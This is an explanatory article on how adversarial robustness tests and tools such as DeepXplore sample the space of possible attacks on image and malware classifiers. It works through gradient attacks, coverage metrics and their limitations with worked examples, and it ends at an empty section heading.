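# How much of the space of possible attacks adversarial robustness tests cover, and how DeepXplore and similar tools sample it

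## Adversarial inputs and the region around an input

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning model keeps giving correct answers when someone deliberately chooses inputs to make it fail. Developers test it by altering ordinary inputs, running the model on the results and counting the errors. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao et al., 2017) presented a tool that generates the altered inputs automatically and reports what share of a neural network's neurons they activated. Similar tools followed. Every such test tries a limited number of inputs, but an attacker can use any input that works and often needs only one. What a passed test implies about the untried inputs depends partly on geometry and partly on what attackers can do, and both need a few definitions.

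### Classifiers, gradients and decision boundaries

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It receives a picture as a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey image and three for a colour one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines a network as a function F that turns an input x into a list of scores, one per class, each between 0 and 1 and together adding up to 1. The label C(x) is the class with the highest score, and people usually read that score as the model's confidence.

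Layers of neurons connect the input to the scores. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The function's output is the neuron's activation. DeepXplore measures the thoroughness of testing by neuron coverage, which counts the neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold for at least one test input. Training adjusts the weights until the network labels a large set of examples correctly.

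The gradient with respect to the input lists, for each input number, the rate at which some output of the network changes when that number increases slightly and the others stay fixed. As Pei and colleagues explain, a search for failures changes the input while holding the weights fixed, whereas training uses a gradient to change the weights. One backward pass through the network computes every entry, so the gradient takes little computation even for an image with millions of pixels. Computing it directly requires access to the weights.

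Every possible image can be treated as a point in a space with one axis for each number in the input. The classifier divides this space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where its answer changes from one class to another. An adversarial input is one that somebody has chosen or altered to make the model get it wrong. Most of the literature uses the term "adversarial example", which *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced for images with changes too small to notice.

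The familiar case is a photograph of a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, began with a picture that the network GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They computed the gradient of the network's error with respect to the picture, kept only the sign of each entry, and moved every colour value by 0.007 in the direction that made the error larger. That step corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary 8-bit image can record. To a person the picture still showed the same panda. GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon", with 99.3% confidence. The recipe, known as the fast gradient sign method, fits on one line:

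x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here J is the error, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the input, and ε is the step size. The original photograph x is the seed input, the ordinary input from which a test or attack starts.

### Distance, and the ball around a seed

"Slightly altered" needs a measure. Two distances dominate the literature on images:

- The L∞ distance between x and x′ is the largest change to any single value, max |xᵢ − x′ᵢ|. It puts no limit on how many values change.
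- The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, √Σ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)². A large change to one pixel and many small changes to many pixels can come to the same total.

The ball of radius ε around a seed is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it. Under L∞ this ball is a box, since each value may change by up to ε independently of the rest. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) defines a point from class c as having an ε-adversarial example if some point within distance ε of it receives a label other than c. Most tests use some form of this definition.

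Many papers justify using a ball on the ground that a change nobody can see should not change the answer. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, offers a more practical reason. Scoring a model on an altered image requires the correct label, and paying people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. An image close enough to a labelled one can be given the same label. On this view, ε should be as large as possible without changing the true class, even if people can see the change.

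The choice of distance affects whether the region around an input includes images from other classes. Goodfellow compares images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1. Leaving out the 1s, which often resemble 7s, the closest pair of digits from different classes under L2 is a 4 and a 9, which are 2.83 apart. A 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 added to each pixel is still a 4, but it is 4.8 away from the clean image. An L2 ball wide enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also include a 9. Under L∞, the noisy 4 is 0.3 from the clean image and the closest pair from different classes is 0.76 apart, so a ball can include the noisy 4 without reaching another class. Still, none of these distances follows human judgement closely. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues,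 2018) points out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but, for most pictures, is a large change under all of them.

### Three sets and two gaps

A claim of robustness involves three sets of inputs, and confusion between them accounts for much of the trouble in reading one.

The inputs tried are those on which somebody ran the model. The declared attack set is larger and contains every input the test's designers say they are considering, usually all inputs within one fixed distance of any seed on a list. The feasible attack set contains every input that a real attacker could produce and would gain from, however far it is from any seed.

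Suppose a team tests a road-sign classifier on 1,000 photographs of stop signs, allows each colour value to change by at most 8 levels out of 255, and runs 40 gradient steps from each photograph. The team tries about 40,000 images from its declared attack set, which consists of 1,000 balls, each containing every image within that limit of one photograph. An attacker can instead put stickers on the sign. A black sticker on a white letter changes the pixels beneath it by most of the brightness range, which puts the image far outside all of those balls.

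Two kinds of missed failure follow. The search gap consists of the failures inside the declared attack set that the test did not find. The scope gap consists of the failures in the feasible attack set that lie outside the declared one. In symbols, let W be the inputs that the model gets wrong, T those tried, D the declared set and A the feasible set:

search gap = (W ∩ D) \ T

scope gap = (W ∩ A) \ D

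More computing time or a better search method can shrink the search gap but not the scope gap, because a search confined to the ball cannot produce the sticker.

The usual score records only whether the model passes or fails at each seed. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) defines the set of successful perturbations of a point x, within the permitted set Δ, as Adv(f, x, ε) = {δ ∈ Δ : f(x + εδ) ≠ f(x)}. The model passes at x if this set is empty, so a single successful perturbation shows that it fails there, even if the test misses many others. The search gap affects the score at seeds where the test finds nothing, because the set may still contain perturbations that the search missed.

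How large the scope gap is depends on the attacker. Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they must preserve, and only the first of their five cases resembles a small ball:

| What the attacker must respect | Example |
|---|---|
| Alter a given input so that no one can tell | Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case |
| Alter a given input but keep its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter, by cropping or re-filming it |
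| Supply any input that looks genuine | Walking past guards and a face-recognition camera in a disguise |
| Supply any input that carries some payload | Spam that still advertises, malware that still runs |
| Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

The last three rows do not require a seed. A spammer, for instance, composes the image from scratch. Goodfellow, who helped coin the term "adversarial example", now counts such inputs too. He deliberately looked for a strange setting and photographed an apple inside a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material".

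Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that robustness inside the ball does not imply robustness against realistic attackers, but argue that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail against them too. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, likewise call robustness inside the ball necessary but not sufficient. This argument is persuasive when the attacker uploads a file and can set every pixel exactly. It is weaker when the attacker works through a camera or has to keep a malicious program running, because some points in the ball may then be impossible to produce. The ball can also leave out many inputs that an attacker could produce.

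A ball around the seed makes sense for images because the right answer depends on the seed. Changing a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog and getting the answer "dog" is not an attack. For language models, the rule that a chatbot should never produce harmful instructions applies whatever the seed, so, as Rando and colleagues observe, researchers almost always leave the permitted prompts unbounded. This puts every possible text in scope, which removes the scope gap for prompts but turns all of it into search gap.

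### How many inputs a ball holds

An MNIST image is grey and has 28 by 28 pixels, with brightness levels from 0 to 255. If each of the 784 pixels can move by up to 25 levels either way, it can take 51 values, which makes 51⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹³³⁹, images around one seed. Clipping can reduce this number, because a pixel already at black cannot get darker, but even if it left only 26 values for every pixel, about 10¹¹⁰⁹ images would remain. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and under the common limit of 8/255 each can take 17 levels, which makes 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, images. A computer testing a billion images a second for a billion years would test roughly 3 × 10²⁵.

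The ball also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible images. There are about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, and the ball around one seed holds about one in 10⁵⁴⁹ of them. Most of the rest look like static, but there are still too many meaningful ones to list. For colour pictures of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels, *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) puts the total above 10⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ and cites 10⁴⁰⁰ as a very conservative lower bound on the number that a camera could capture.

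The ball around an input contains too many points to test them all, but a few thousand random draws still give a good estimate of the model's average accuracy there, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people works about as well for a large country as for a small one. But an attacker does not draw at random, and random draws can miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure.

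A made-up classifier, simple enough to work out by hand, shows how much the results of random and directed search can differ. It multiplies each of the 784 pixel values by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05, adds up the products, and answers "3" if the total is above zero and "7" if it is below. The seed input's total is 2, and each pixel may change by up to 0.1, about 25 brightness levels.

If every pixel changes by 0.1 in a random direction, each change adds 0.005 to the score or subtracts 0.005 from it. These contributions mostly cancel, leaving a typical total of 0.005 × √784 = 0.14. Reaching the decision boundary takes a total of −2, about fourteen times the typical size, and the chance of that is below one in 10⁴⁴. The gradient, which for this classifier is just the list of weights, always gives a successful attack in a single calculation. When each pixel moves by 0.1 against the sign of its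 weight, all 784 contributions lower the score, which falls by 3.92 to −1.92, and the answer becomes "7". More than 10¹⁸⁰ combinations of increases and decreases would change the answer to "7", but random trials would practically never find one.

The same calculation can prove that a seed is safe without testing any images. The largest drop that any permitted change can cause is 3.92, so a seed that scores 4 is safe from every image in its ball.

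Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the effects of many tiny changes add up in proportion to the number of inputs. On a linear classifier separating 3s from 7s, their method with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at one point is only a local guide, but experiments on them also show that optimised changes cause far more errors than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues described adversarial inputs as "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. On two small digit-reading networks, optimised changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy on the training images to zero, while random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. Even with noise of size 1, which left the digits hardly readable, accuracy was still 51%.

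High-dimensional geometry explains part of this. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* gives the example of a high-dimensional sphere, where almost every point lies a short distance from any given half. If one class occupied that half, almost every point in the other half would be close to the boundary. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a related result for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. With random weights, such a network has an adversarial input at an L2 distance of about ‖x‖/√d from a typical input x, where d is the number of input values and ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector. One gradient step reaches it with probability at least 0.95. For d = 3,072, the ratio 1/√d is just under 2%, though the theorem does not specify a constant factor in the distance. The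 proof assumes a fixed number of layers, limits on their widths and a smooth activation function, which excludes ReLU. The main limitation is that the result covers only untrained networks, so it shows that adversarial inputs are normally nearby before training, but not how far training can push them away.

### Testing, attacking and verifying

*The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) defines testing as running a system under several conditions and watching for defects, and verification as producing a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances. A test that finds n failing inputs shows that at least n exist. Security requires evidence that at most n exist, which no number of passed trials can show.

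Attacking counts as testing in this division, but it gets a separate name because it chooses its inputs differently. A plain test uses inputs selected without regard to the model's weak points, such as held-out photographs or random noise. An attack uses what it can learn about the model, often the gradient, to search for an input that makes the model fail. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on that input. If it finds none, the ball may contain no adversarial input, or the attack may have been weak, badly tuned or misled. Some defences mislead attacks by making the gradient useless for finding adversarial inputs without moving the decision boundary.

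Carlini and Wagner describe the same division in terms of distance, which reverses the words "upper" and "lower". If an attack finds an adversarial input at distance 0.05 from a seed, the model's robustness there is at most 0.05. If a proof excludes every adversarial input up to 0.01, it is at least 0.01. The true value lies between these bounds, and a stronger attack can reduce the upper bound while a sharper proof can raise the lower one. The bounds are equal for the toy classifier above, but generally not for deep networks, because computing the exact value is NP-hard, meaning that no known method keeps the running time from growing very rapidly as networks get larger.

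Goodfellow and Papernot did not keep to their own distinction throughout the essay. They also introduced CleverHans, a library of standard attacks, and wrote that high accuracy against one of them "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", which contradicts their argument a few paragraphs earlier. Two years later both co-wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which says that running existing attacks with default settings is not sufficient, even when those attacks are the best available. More recently, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that flawed attack tools can invalidate the robustness claims based on them, and presents AttackBench, a public ranking of attack implementations by how well they expose a model's worst case.

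Verification is the only one of these methods that can fully close the search gap. A certificate, a mathematical guarantee that the answer stays the same everywhere in a stated region, covers all 10¹³³⁹ images in a ball at once. The 2017 essay named two limits that better proofs do not remove. First, a proof applies to the neighbourhood of particular seeds, and nobody can list every ordinary input that a model will receive. Second, the neighbourhoods are small balls mainly because people agree that everything inside such a small ball belongs to one class. The region over which the answer should stay constant is presumably larger, and no one knows how to specify its shape.

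## How DeepXplore generates and judges test inputs

A test that stays inside a small ball around the seed input can reuse the seed's label. A test that changes an image visibly needs another way to decide whether the model's answer is wrong, which software testers call an oracle. Pei and colleagues gave DeepXplore an oracle that needs no labels. It runs several models built for the same task on each altered input and looks for disagreement. If one model answers "car" and another answers "face", at least one of them is wrong.

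DeepXplore gives several models the same input and checks whether they disagree, a method called differential testing. Programmers had already used it on C compilers and PDF viewers, where programs that follow the same standard should behave the same way. An input on which the models disagree is called a difference-inducing input. The disagreement does not show which model is wrong, and it proves that at least one is wrong only when the task has a single right answer.

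### The search, step by step

DeepXplore needs at least two trained models, access to their weights, and a supply of unlabelled seeds. It handles each seed in five steps:

1. Take a seed x that every model assigns to the same class, c.
2. Choose one model at random as the model to turn, meaning the one whose answer the search will try to change.
3. Compute an objective that combines disagreement with neuron coverage, and the gradient of that objective with respect to x.
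4. Adjust the gradient so that the next step obeys the user's constraints, such as keeping pixel values between 0 and 255, and move x along it.
5. Run all the models on the new x. If the chosen model now disagrees with the others, save x as a test, record which neurons it activated and go on to the next seed. Otherwise return to step 3.

The tool cycles through the seeds until neuron coverage reaches the user's target. With Fⱼ as the model to turn, the objective is

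obj(x) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ Fᵢ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

Here Fᵢ(x)[c] is the probability that model i assigns to class c. The sum grows when the other models become more confident in the original answer, and the λ₁ term grows when the chosen model becomes less confident in it. A larger λ₁ puts more weight on turning the chosen model, and a smaller one on keeping the rest where they are. The last term is the output of one neuron, n, that no saved test has activated yet. DeepXplore picks n at random at each step, and λ₂ sets how strongly the search tries to activate it. (The published pseudocode picks one such neuron in every model and adds up their outputs.)

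The search stops at the first disagreement, so each visit to a seed produces at most one failing input. The search does not measure how many other failing inputs are nearby or how close the nearest one is to the seed.

### Two steps on a pair of toy models

Two made-up models with only two input numbers show the arithmetic. Each one outputs its probability that the input is a car, and answers "car" above 0.5 and "face" below it:

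F₁ = σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

F₂ = σ(2x₁ − x₂)

The sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the seed (1, 0.5), F₁ is 0.622 and F₂ is 0.818, so both models answer "car". In this example, DeepXplore tries to change F₁'s answer, using a step size of 1. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0, the objective is F₂ − F₁.

The slope of σ(z) is σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which at the seed is 0.235 for F₁ and 0.149 for F₂. The gradient of F₁ is 0.235 × (1, 1), and that of F₂ is 0.149 × (2, −1). Subtracting F₁'s gradient from F₂'s gives (0.063, −0.384), and adding this to the seed gives the point (1.063, 0.116). Both models still classify this point as "car", though F₁ has dropped to 0.545. The difference between the gradients is now (−0.040, −0.352), and adding it gives (1.024, −0.236). There F₁ is 0.447 and F₂ is 0.907, so the models disagree and the search stops.

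Suppose one of the models also contains a hidden neuron h = σ(x₂ − x₁) that counts as active when its output exceeds 0.5. At the seed its output is 0.378, so it is inactive. With λ₂ = 1, the coverage term adds the gradient of h to both steps. In the first step, this gradient is 0.235 × (−1, 1).

| | Point | F₁ | F₂ | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | (1, 0.5) | 0.622 | 0.818 | 0.378 |
| Step 1, λ₂ = 0 | (1.063, 0.116) | 0.545 | 0.882 | 0.279 |
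| Step 2, λ₂ = 0 | (1.024, −0.236) | 0.447 | 0.907 | 0.221 |
| Step 1, λ₂ = 1 | (0.828, 0.351) | 0.545 | 0.787 | 0.383 |
| Step 2, λ₂ = 1 | (0.680, 0.171) | 0.463 | 0.766 | 0.376 |

Both searches find a disagreement in two steps, but at different points. The coverage term is meant to produce this difference, because Pei and colleagues worried that a search for disagreement alone would keep finding the same underlying mistake. In this example, the search finds a disagreement and ends before the neuron activates.

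When a ReLU neuron's sum is negative, a small enough change to the input leaves its output at zero. Its gradient is therefore also zero, so the coverage term gives no direction for changing the input to activate the neuron.

### What neuron coverage counts

Let T be the set of tests, N the set of neurons and t the activation threshold. Neuron coverage is

NCov(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

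The paper's formula has "for all x" where this one has "for at least one x". That must be a mistake, because in the experiments a neuron counts as covered when its output exceeds the threshold for at least one input. Under the printed formula, adding a test could never raise coverage and might lower it.

Neuron coverage also depends on what counts as one neuron. A convolutional layer applies each of its filters at every position in the image, producing a grid of outputs per filter. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, from a later testing toolkit, averages each grid into a single number and treats that as one neuron. The totals in the DeepXplore paper fit the same convention. VGG-16, a network for classifying photographs, has 4,224 convolution filters in its standard layout. Its pooling layers, which shrink the grids, add 1,472 outputs, and its fully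 connected layers, in which every neuron receives all the outputs of the layer before, add 9,192. The sum is 14,888, the number that Pei and colleagues list. Averaging discards position, so a filter that responds to edges can count as covered whether the edge is in the middle of the road or in the sky.

To justify neuron coverage, DeepXplore first compares it with code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests executes. Ten random inputs achieved 100% code coverage of every network in the study, because a network runs the same code whatever the input. With the threshold at 0.75, the same inputs covered at most 34% of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in one ImageNet model. A second experiment used LeNet-5, a small digit-reading network with 268 neurons, about 84 of which were active for a typical image. Two images of the same digit shared 74 active neurons on average,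 compared with 46 for two images of different digits.

Neuron coverage, unlike code coverage, depends on the content of an input, but this does not show that tests with higher coverage find more errors. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) later disputed that assumption. Results in the DeepXplore paper also give reason to doubt it, since covering every neuron did not expose every failure. The complete test set of PDF files reached 100% neuron coverage, yet a search that started from 2,000 of those files produced between 789 and 1,253 disagreements per model.

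The main comparison used the same number of inputs for each method, equal to 1% of each test set. On average, DeepXplore covered 34.4% more neurons than randomly selected test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs made by the method of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. Pei and colleagues concluded that adversarial inputs leave much of a network's logic unexplored. But the adversarial inputs covered almost the same number of neurons as the random ones, even though only the adversarial inputs were built to cause errors. This also suggests that neuron coverage is a poor guide to how thoroughly a model has been attacked.

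DeepXplore also reached full coverage quickly, taking nine seeds and about seven seconds on a laptop for the three MNIST networks, and 35 seeds and about 45 seconds for the ImageNet networks. For the digit, photograph and driving models, however, the coverage figures leave out the fully connected layers, because some of their neurons were very hard to activate. This excludes 9,192 of the 14,888 neurons in VGG-16, or 62%. In LeNet-5, going by the standard layout, only 44 of 268 neurons are counted.

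Even without that exclusion, a small number of tests can reach full coverage. Each neuron has to fire for only one input, so if every neuron can fire, some set of at most |N| tests covers them all. For 44 neurons, that is at most 44 tests. Those neurons can be on or off in 2⁴⁴ combinations, about 18 trillion, and neuron coverage does not distinguish between them. Once coverage reaches 100%, further tests cannot change it, even if they make the model fail.

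### Where the test inputs lie

DeepXplore's declared attack set depends on the constraints the user imposes in step 4. Pei and colleagues tried three constraints for images and one for each kind of malware file, all meant to keep the altered inputs realistic.

The lighting constraint makes an image brighter or darker. At each step it adds the same amount to every pixel value or subtracts the same amount from all of them, depending on the sign of the gradient's average entry. Every image that the search can reach from a seed x therefore has the form

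x + k · (1, 1, …, 1)

apart from pixels that hit pure black or pure white. In the space of images this is a line. The toy models show how it confines the search. At the seed (1, 0.5) the average gradient entry is negative, so the search darkens the input and can visit only points of the form (1 − d, 0.5 − d). F₁ drops below 0.5 as soon as d exceeds 0.25, while F₂ stays above 0.5 until d reaches 1.5, so a search with small steps would stop at a point such as (0.7, 0.2).

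An 8-bit image allows only 511 whole-number brightness shifts, from −255 to +255. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017), by the same four researchers, presents VeriVis, a tool that tries all of them. If VeriVis finds no error, then no whole-number brightness shift of that seed image causes one. Across a range of such transformations, it found up to 64.8 times more violations than gradient-based methods. For brightness alone, exhaustive testing could provide certainty with a few hundred runs of the model, while a gradient search such as DeepXplore's cannot.

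The lighting line and a small ball around the same seed overlap very little, so a result from DeepXplore with this constraint can't replace one from a small-ball attack, or vice versa. If the ball allows each value to move by up to 8 levels, it contains at most 17 of the line's images. The line's other images are outside the ball, so no small-ball attack would try them. Lighting tests can also miss changes that a small-ball attack would find. Suppose that half of the weights in the 784-pixel classifier from the earlier worked example are +0.05 and half are −0.05. A uniform change in brightness then adds as much to the score as it subtracts, so it can't change the answer until some pixels reach black or white. Moving each pixel by 0.1 in the right direction does change the answer.

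DeepXplore's other image constraints each allow a different narrow set of changes. The occlusion constraint imitates an attacker or an accident covering part of the lens. It changes only the pixels inside one small rectangle, which the search may place anywhere. The blackout constraint imitates specks of dirt by darkening several tiny square patches. Neither constraint limits how much a pixel's value may change, so the results can be far outside a small L∞ ball even though most of the image is unchanged.

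For malware, the constraints come closer to what an attacker can do. The Android data describe each app by 545,333 yes-or-no features, and DeepXplore may change only those that come from the manifest, the file in which an app declares its components and permissions. It may add entries but not delete them, so the program's code stays intact and the app keeps every permission it needs. This rule is meant to keep the malware working, as a real malware author would, and does not limit its distance from the seed. One malicious app passed as benign after the search added several entries, including a declaration that the app uses Bluetooth.

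Two independent measurements suggest how much the lighting tests change an image. In *DLFuzz*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2018) reran DeepXplore on MNIST digits and measured an average L2 distance of 8.26 between seed and test, against about 0.28 for their own tool, which keeps its changes invisible. Pei and colleagues, also using MNIST digits, found that the sum of all pixel changes averaged between 171 and 283. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a uniform shift of 0.3 gives an L2 distance of 8.4 and a sum of 235, so the two results are consistent. Such a shift is about 75 brightness levels out of 255, far outside a ball of 8 levels.

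Tests that go this far may no longer resemble anything the model should handle. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, checked this with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns what the training images look like and estimates how probable a new image is. They set the probability cut-off by having the autoencoder separate digits from pictures of clothing, then applied it to DeepXplore's tests of four MNIST classifiers. The autoencoder rejected more than 90% of the occlusion tests and fewer than 1% of the blackout tests. It rejected 94% and 63% of the lighting tests for two of the classifiers, and under 1% for the other two.

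The rejected tests raised the coverage figures. On LeNet-1, the smallest classifier, the tests that passed the check covered 38.5% of the neurons, while the rejected ones covered 55.8%. Generating stranger images can therefore increase neuron coverage. To address this, Dola and colleagues added the autoencoder's estimate to DeepXplore's objective. On MNIST, this produced 5.6 times as many acceptable tests from the same seeds, with coverage at least as high.

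They call the rejected tests "invalid", which suits a developer checking how well a digit reader handles digits but suits a security test less well. A picture with a rectangle over part of it differs from the training data, yet anyone can produce one by holding a card in front of the camera. Filtering by resemblance to the training data can therefore remove inputs in the feasible attack set along with the nonsense.

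Comparisons of tools by coverage have a similar weakness. *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced DeepConcolic and reported much higher neuron coverage for it than for DeepXplore under any of the three image constraints. But when Dola and colleagues ran both tools on MNIST, giving DeepConcolic one seed and twelve hours and DeepXplore 500 seeds, DeepXplore matched DeepConcolic on one network and did better on three. The autoencoder rejected every DeepConcolic test.

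### What the search found

Pei and colleagues tested fifteen models, three for each of five kinds of data, and started each run from 2,000 randomly chosen seed inputs. For the image models, they used only the lighting constraint, except when producing sample images of the other constraints.

| Data | Models (neurons) | Difference-inducing inputs found |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | LeNet-1 (52), LeNet-4 (148), LeNet-5 (268) | 1,073; 1,968; 827 |
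| Photographs (ImageNet) | VGG-16 (14,888), VGG-19 (16,168), ResNet50 (94,059) | 1,969; 1,976; 1,996 |
| Road scenes | Three versions of Nvidia's DAVE-2 steering network (1,560; 1,560; 844) | 1,720; 1,866; 1,930 |
| PDF files | Three malware detectors (402; 602; 802) | 1,103; 789; 1,253 |
| Android apps | Three malware detectors (402; 102; 212) | 2,000; 2,000; 2,000 |

DeepXplore took less than a second on average to generate each test on a laptop. In the best-known example, a DAVE-2 model correctly steers left on a road photograph but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version.

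These counts show that failures are easy to find. They are much weaker as estimates of how often a model fails, because the search was designed to find disagreements and the researchers chose its settings partly to find as many as possible. The counts also can't be used to rank the models, because each model's count depends on the models it is compared with. A reliable model compared with two unreliable ones will be involved in many disagreements.

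To measure the coverage term's effect, Pei and colleagues ran the search on 2,000 MNIST seeds with λ₂ = 0 and again with λ₂ = 1, and repeated the comparison three times. Diversity in the table is the average sum of pixel changes between a seed and its tests.

| Run | Neuron coverage, λ₂ = 0 → 1 | Diversity, λ₂ = 0 → 1 | Differences found, λ₂ = 0 → 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 237.9 → 283.3 | 871 → 776 |
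| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 194.6 → 253.2 | 789 → 680 |
| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 170.8 → 182.7 | 734 → 658 |

Coverage rose by one to two percentage points, but the number of differences fell by 10% to 14%. Pei and colleagues argue that fewer but more varied failures are more valuable, because anyone can inflate a count of failures by making tiny changes to one failing image.

The argument is sound, but the experiment supports it only weakly because it measures diversity by each test's distance from the seed, not by the distance between tests. Under the lighting constraint, all the tests from one seed lie on a single line, so a higher score mainly means larger changes in brightness. A set of tests could score well even if they all exposed the same mistake. The coverage term also slowed the search on most datasets. On ImageNet, the time to the first difference rose from 1.55 seconds to 1.85 seconds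 when the term's weight, λ₂, was raised from 0.5 to 3. The lowest weight in that comparison was the fastest on all five datasets.

The generated inputs can also be used to improve a model's accuracy and to find corrupted training data. Pei and colleagues labelled 100 of them by majority vote among the models, added them to the training data of each LeNet network and trained for five more rounds. Accuracy improved by 1 to 3% more than with the same number of random or adversarial images. The researchers also mislabelled 30% of the 9s in a training set as 1s, then compared a network trained on this data with one trained on clean data. They took the inputs that one network classified as 9 and the other as 1, and searched for the closest training images. This correctly identified 95.6% of the corrupted examples. Differential testing is most convincing in a case like this, where the cause of the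 disagreement between models is known.

### Shared mistakes, similar models and missing guarantees

DeepXplore cannot detect a mistake on an input if every model makes the same one. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but expect it to matter little in practice because, they argue, developers mostly build and train their networks independently. In their own experiments, though, the three models for each task learned from the same or overlapping data, so a situation missing from that data was missing for all three.

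In Foretellix's *DeepXplore and new ideas for verifying ML systems* (2017), Yoav Hollander, a specialist in testing hardware and autonomous vehicles, argued that if no developer thought of driving on the left, or of a tsunami, no model will be right and comparing the models will reveal nothing. In replies published there, the DeepXplore researchers accepted this as a limitation of differential testing. They named attacking a single model as the alternative, but a person then has to check the labels once the changes become visible.

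Hollander also asked about transfer, the tendency of an adversarial input made for one model to fool others. The researchers replied that some of the failures they had seen transferred but many did not, and that differential testing aims to find the ones that do not. This aim is reasonable for debugging but awkward for a claim about security, because an attacker who cannot see a model's weights can build an input against a substitute model and hope that it transfers. A comparison between models is most likely to miss the failures that transfer, which are the most useful ones to this attacker.

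DeepXplore also has difficulty finding disagreements between models that are nearly alike. Pei and colleagues compared a LeNet-1 network with variants of itself, using 100 seeds for each comparison. When the variant had one more or one fewer filter in each layer, the search needed about 70 steps to find a disagreement. When the two networks had the same design but their training sets differed by 10,000 of 60,000 images, it needed 257 steps, and when the sets differed by 100 images, it needed 616. When they differed by one image, it found no disagreement within 1,000 steps. An unsuccessful search may therefore mean that the models are good, or only that they are similar.

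Some disagreements between models are not errors. A car may be able to pass an obstacle on either side, and two competent driving models can begin a turn at slightly different moments, both of them safe. Hollander observed that someone then has to review the disagreements by hand, which brings back part of the work that the oracle was supposed to save. He added that a real vehicle has other safety software around its network, which might catch the mistake. The researchers agreed and said that this software should be tested too.

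His main complaint was that the constraints allow small changes to existing inputs, whereas a tester would like to specify drastic but possible changes, such as a picture of people painted on the side of a bus, and rule out impossible ones, such as cars floating in the air. The researchers replied that they had chosen constraints that let a gradient guide the changes. They could rotate a picture or swap one type of car for another only at random, hoping that some change would make the networks disagree. They had also tried starting from random noise, and Foretellix quotes them as saying that the tool still found disagreements, but on images that did not look real. DeepXplore's tests therefore get their realism largely from the seeds, and kinds of scene missing from the seeds will probably be missing from the tests.

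In the 2019 version of their paper, Pei and colleagues list the same problem among the tool's limitations. It covers a small subset of real-world distortions, and for some, such as snow and rain, a usable gradient is hard to compute. They also write that a key limitation is that local gradient search cannot guarantee the absence of errors. The narrow constraints therefore leave a scope gap, and the local search leaves a search gap, even on a line of 511 images, unless it tries them all.

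High coverage does not close either gap. Hollander compared neuron coverage with code coverage, which can reach 100% even if the programmer forgot to write a function, because the missing function has no lines to execute. Similarly, tests could cover every neuron in a driving network that never learned about unprotected left turns. The researchers replied that they completely agreed, and that full neuron coverage "will not provide any guarantees about all possible bugs". They were already thinking about extending the measure from single neurons to paths through the network.

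## Later coverage measures and the cost of running them

Neuron coverage can reach 100% almost at once. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, ran DeepXplore's published code on LeNet-1 and covered every neuron with two inputs at a threshold of zero. Many more failures turned up after coverage was complete. Later researchers changed how the tools search and wrote coverage criteria that are harder to complete. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on such methods and listed more than forty criteria for ordinary feedforward networks alone. The finer criteria generally take more computation, and a few take so much that nobody can use them on a large model.

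### Mutation loops and other searches

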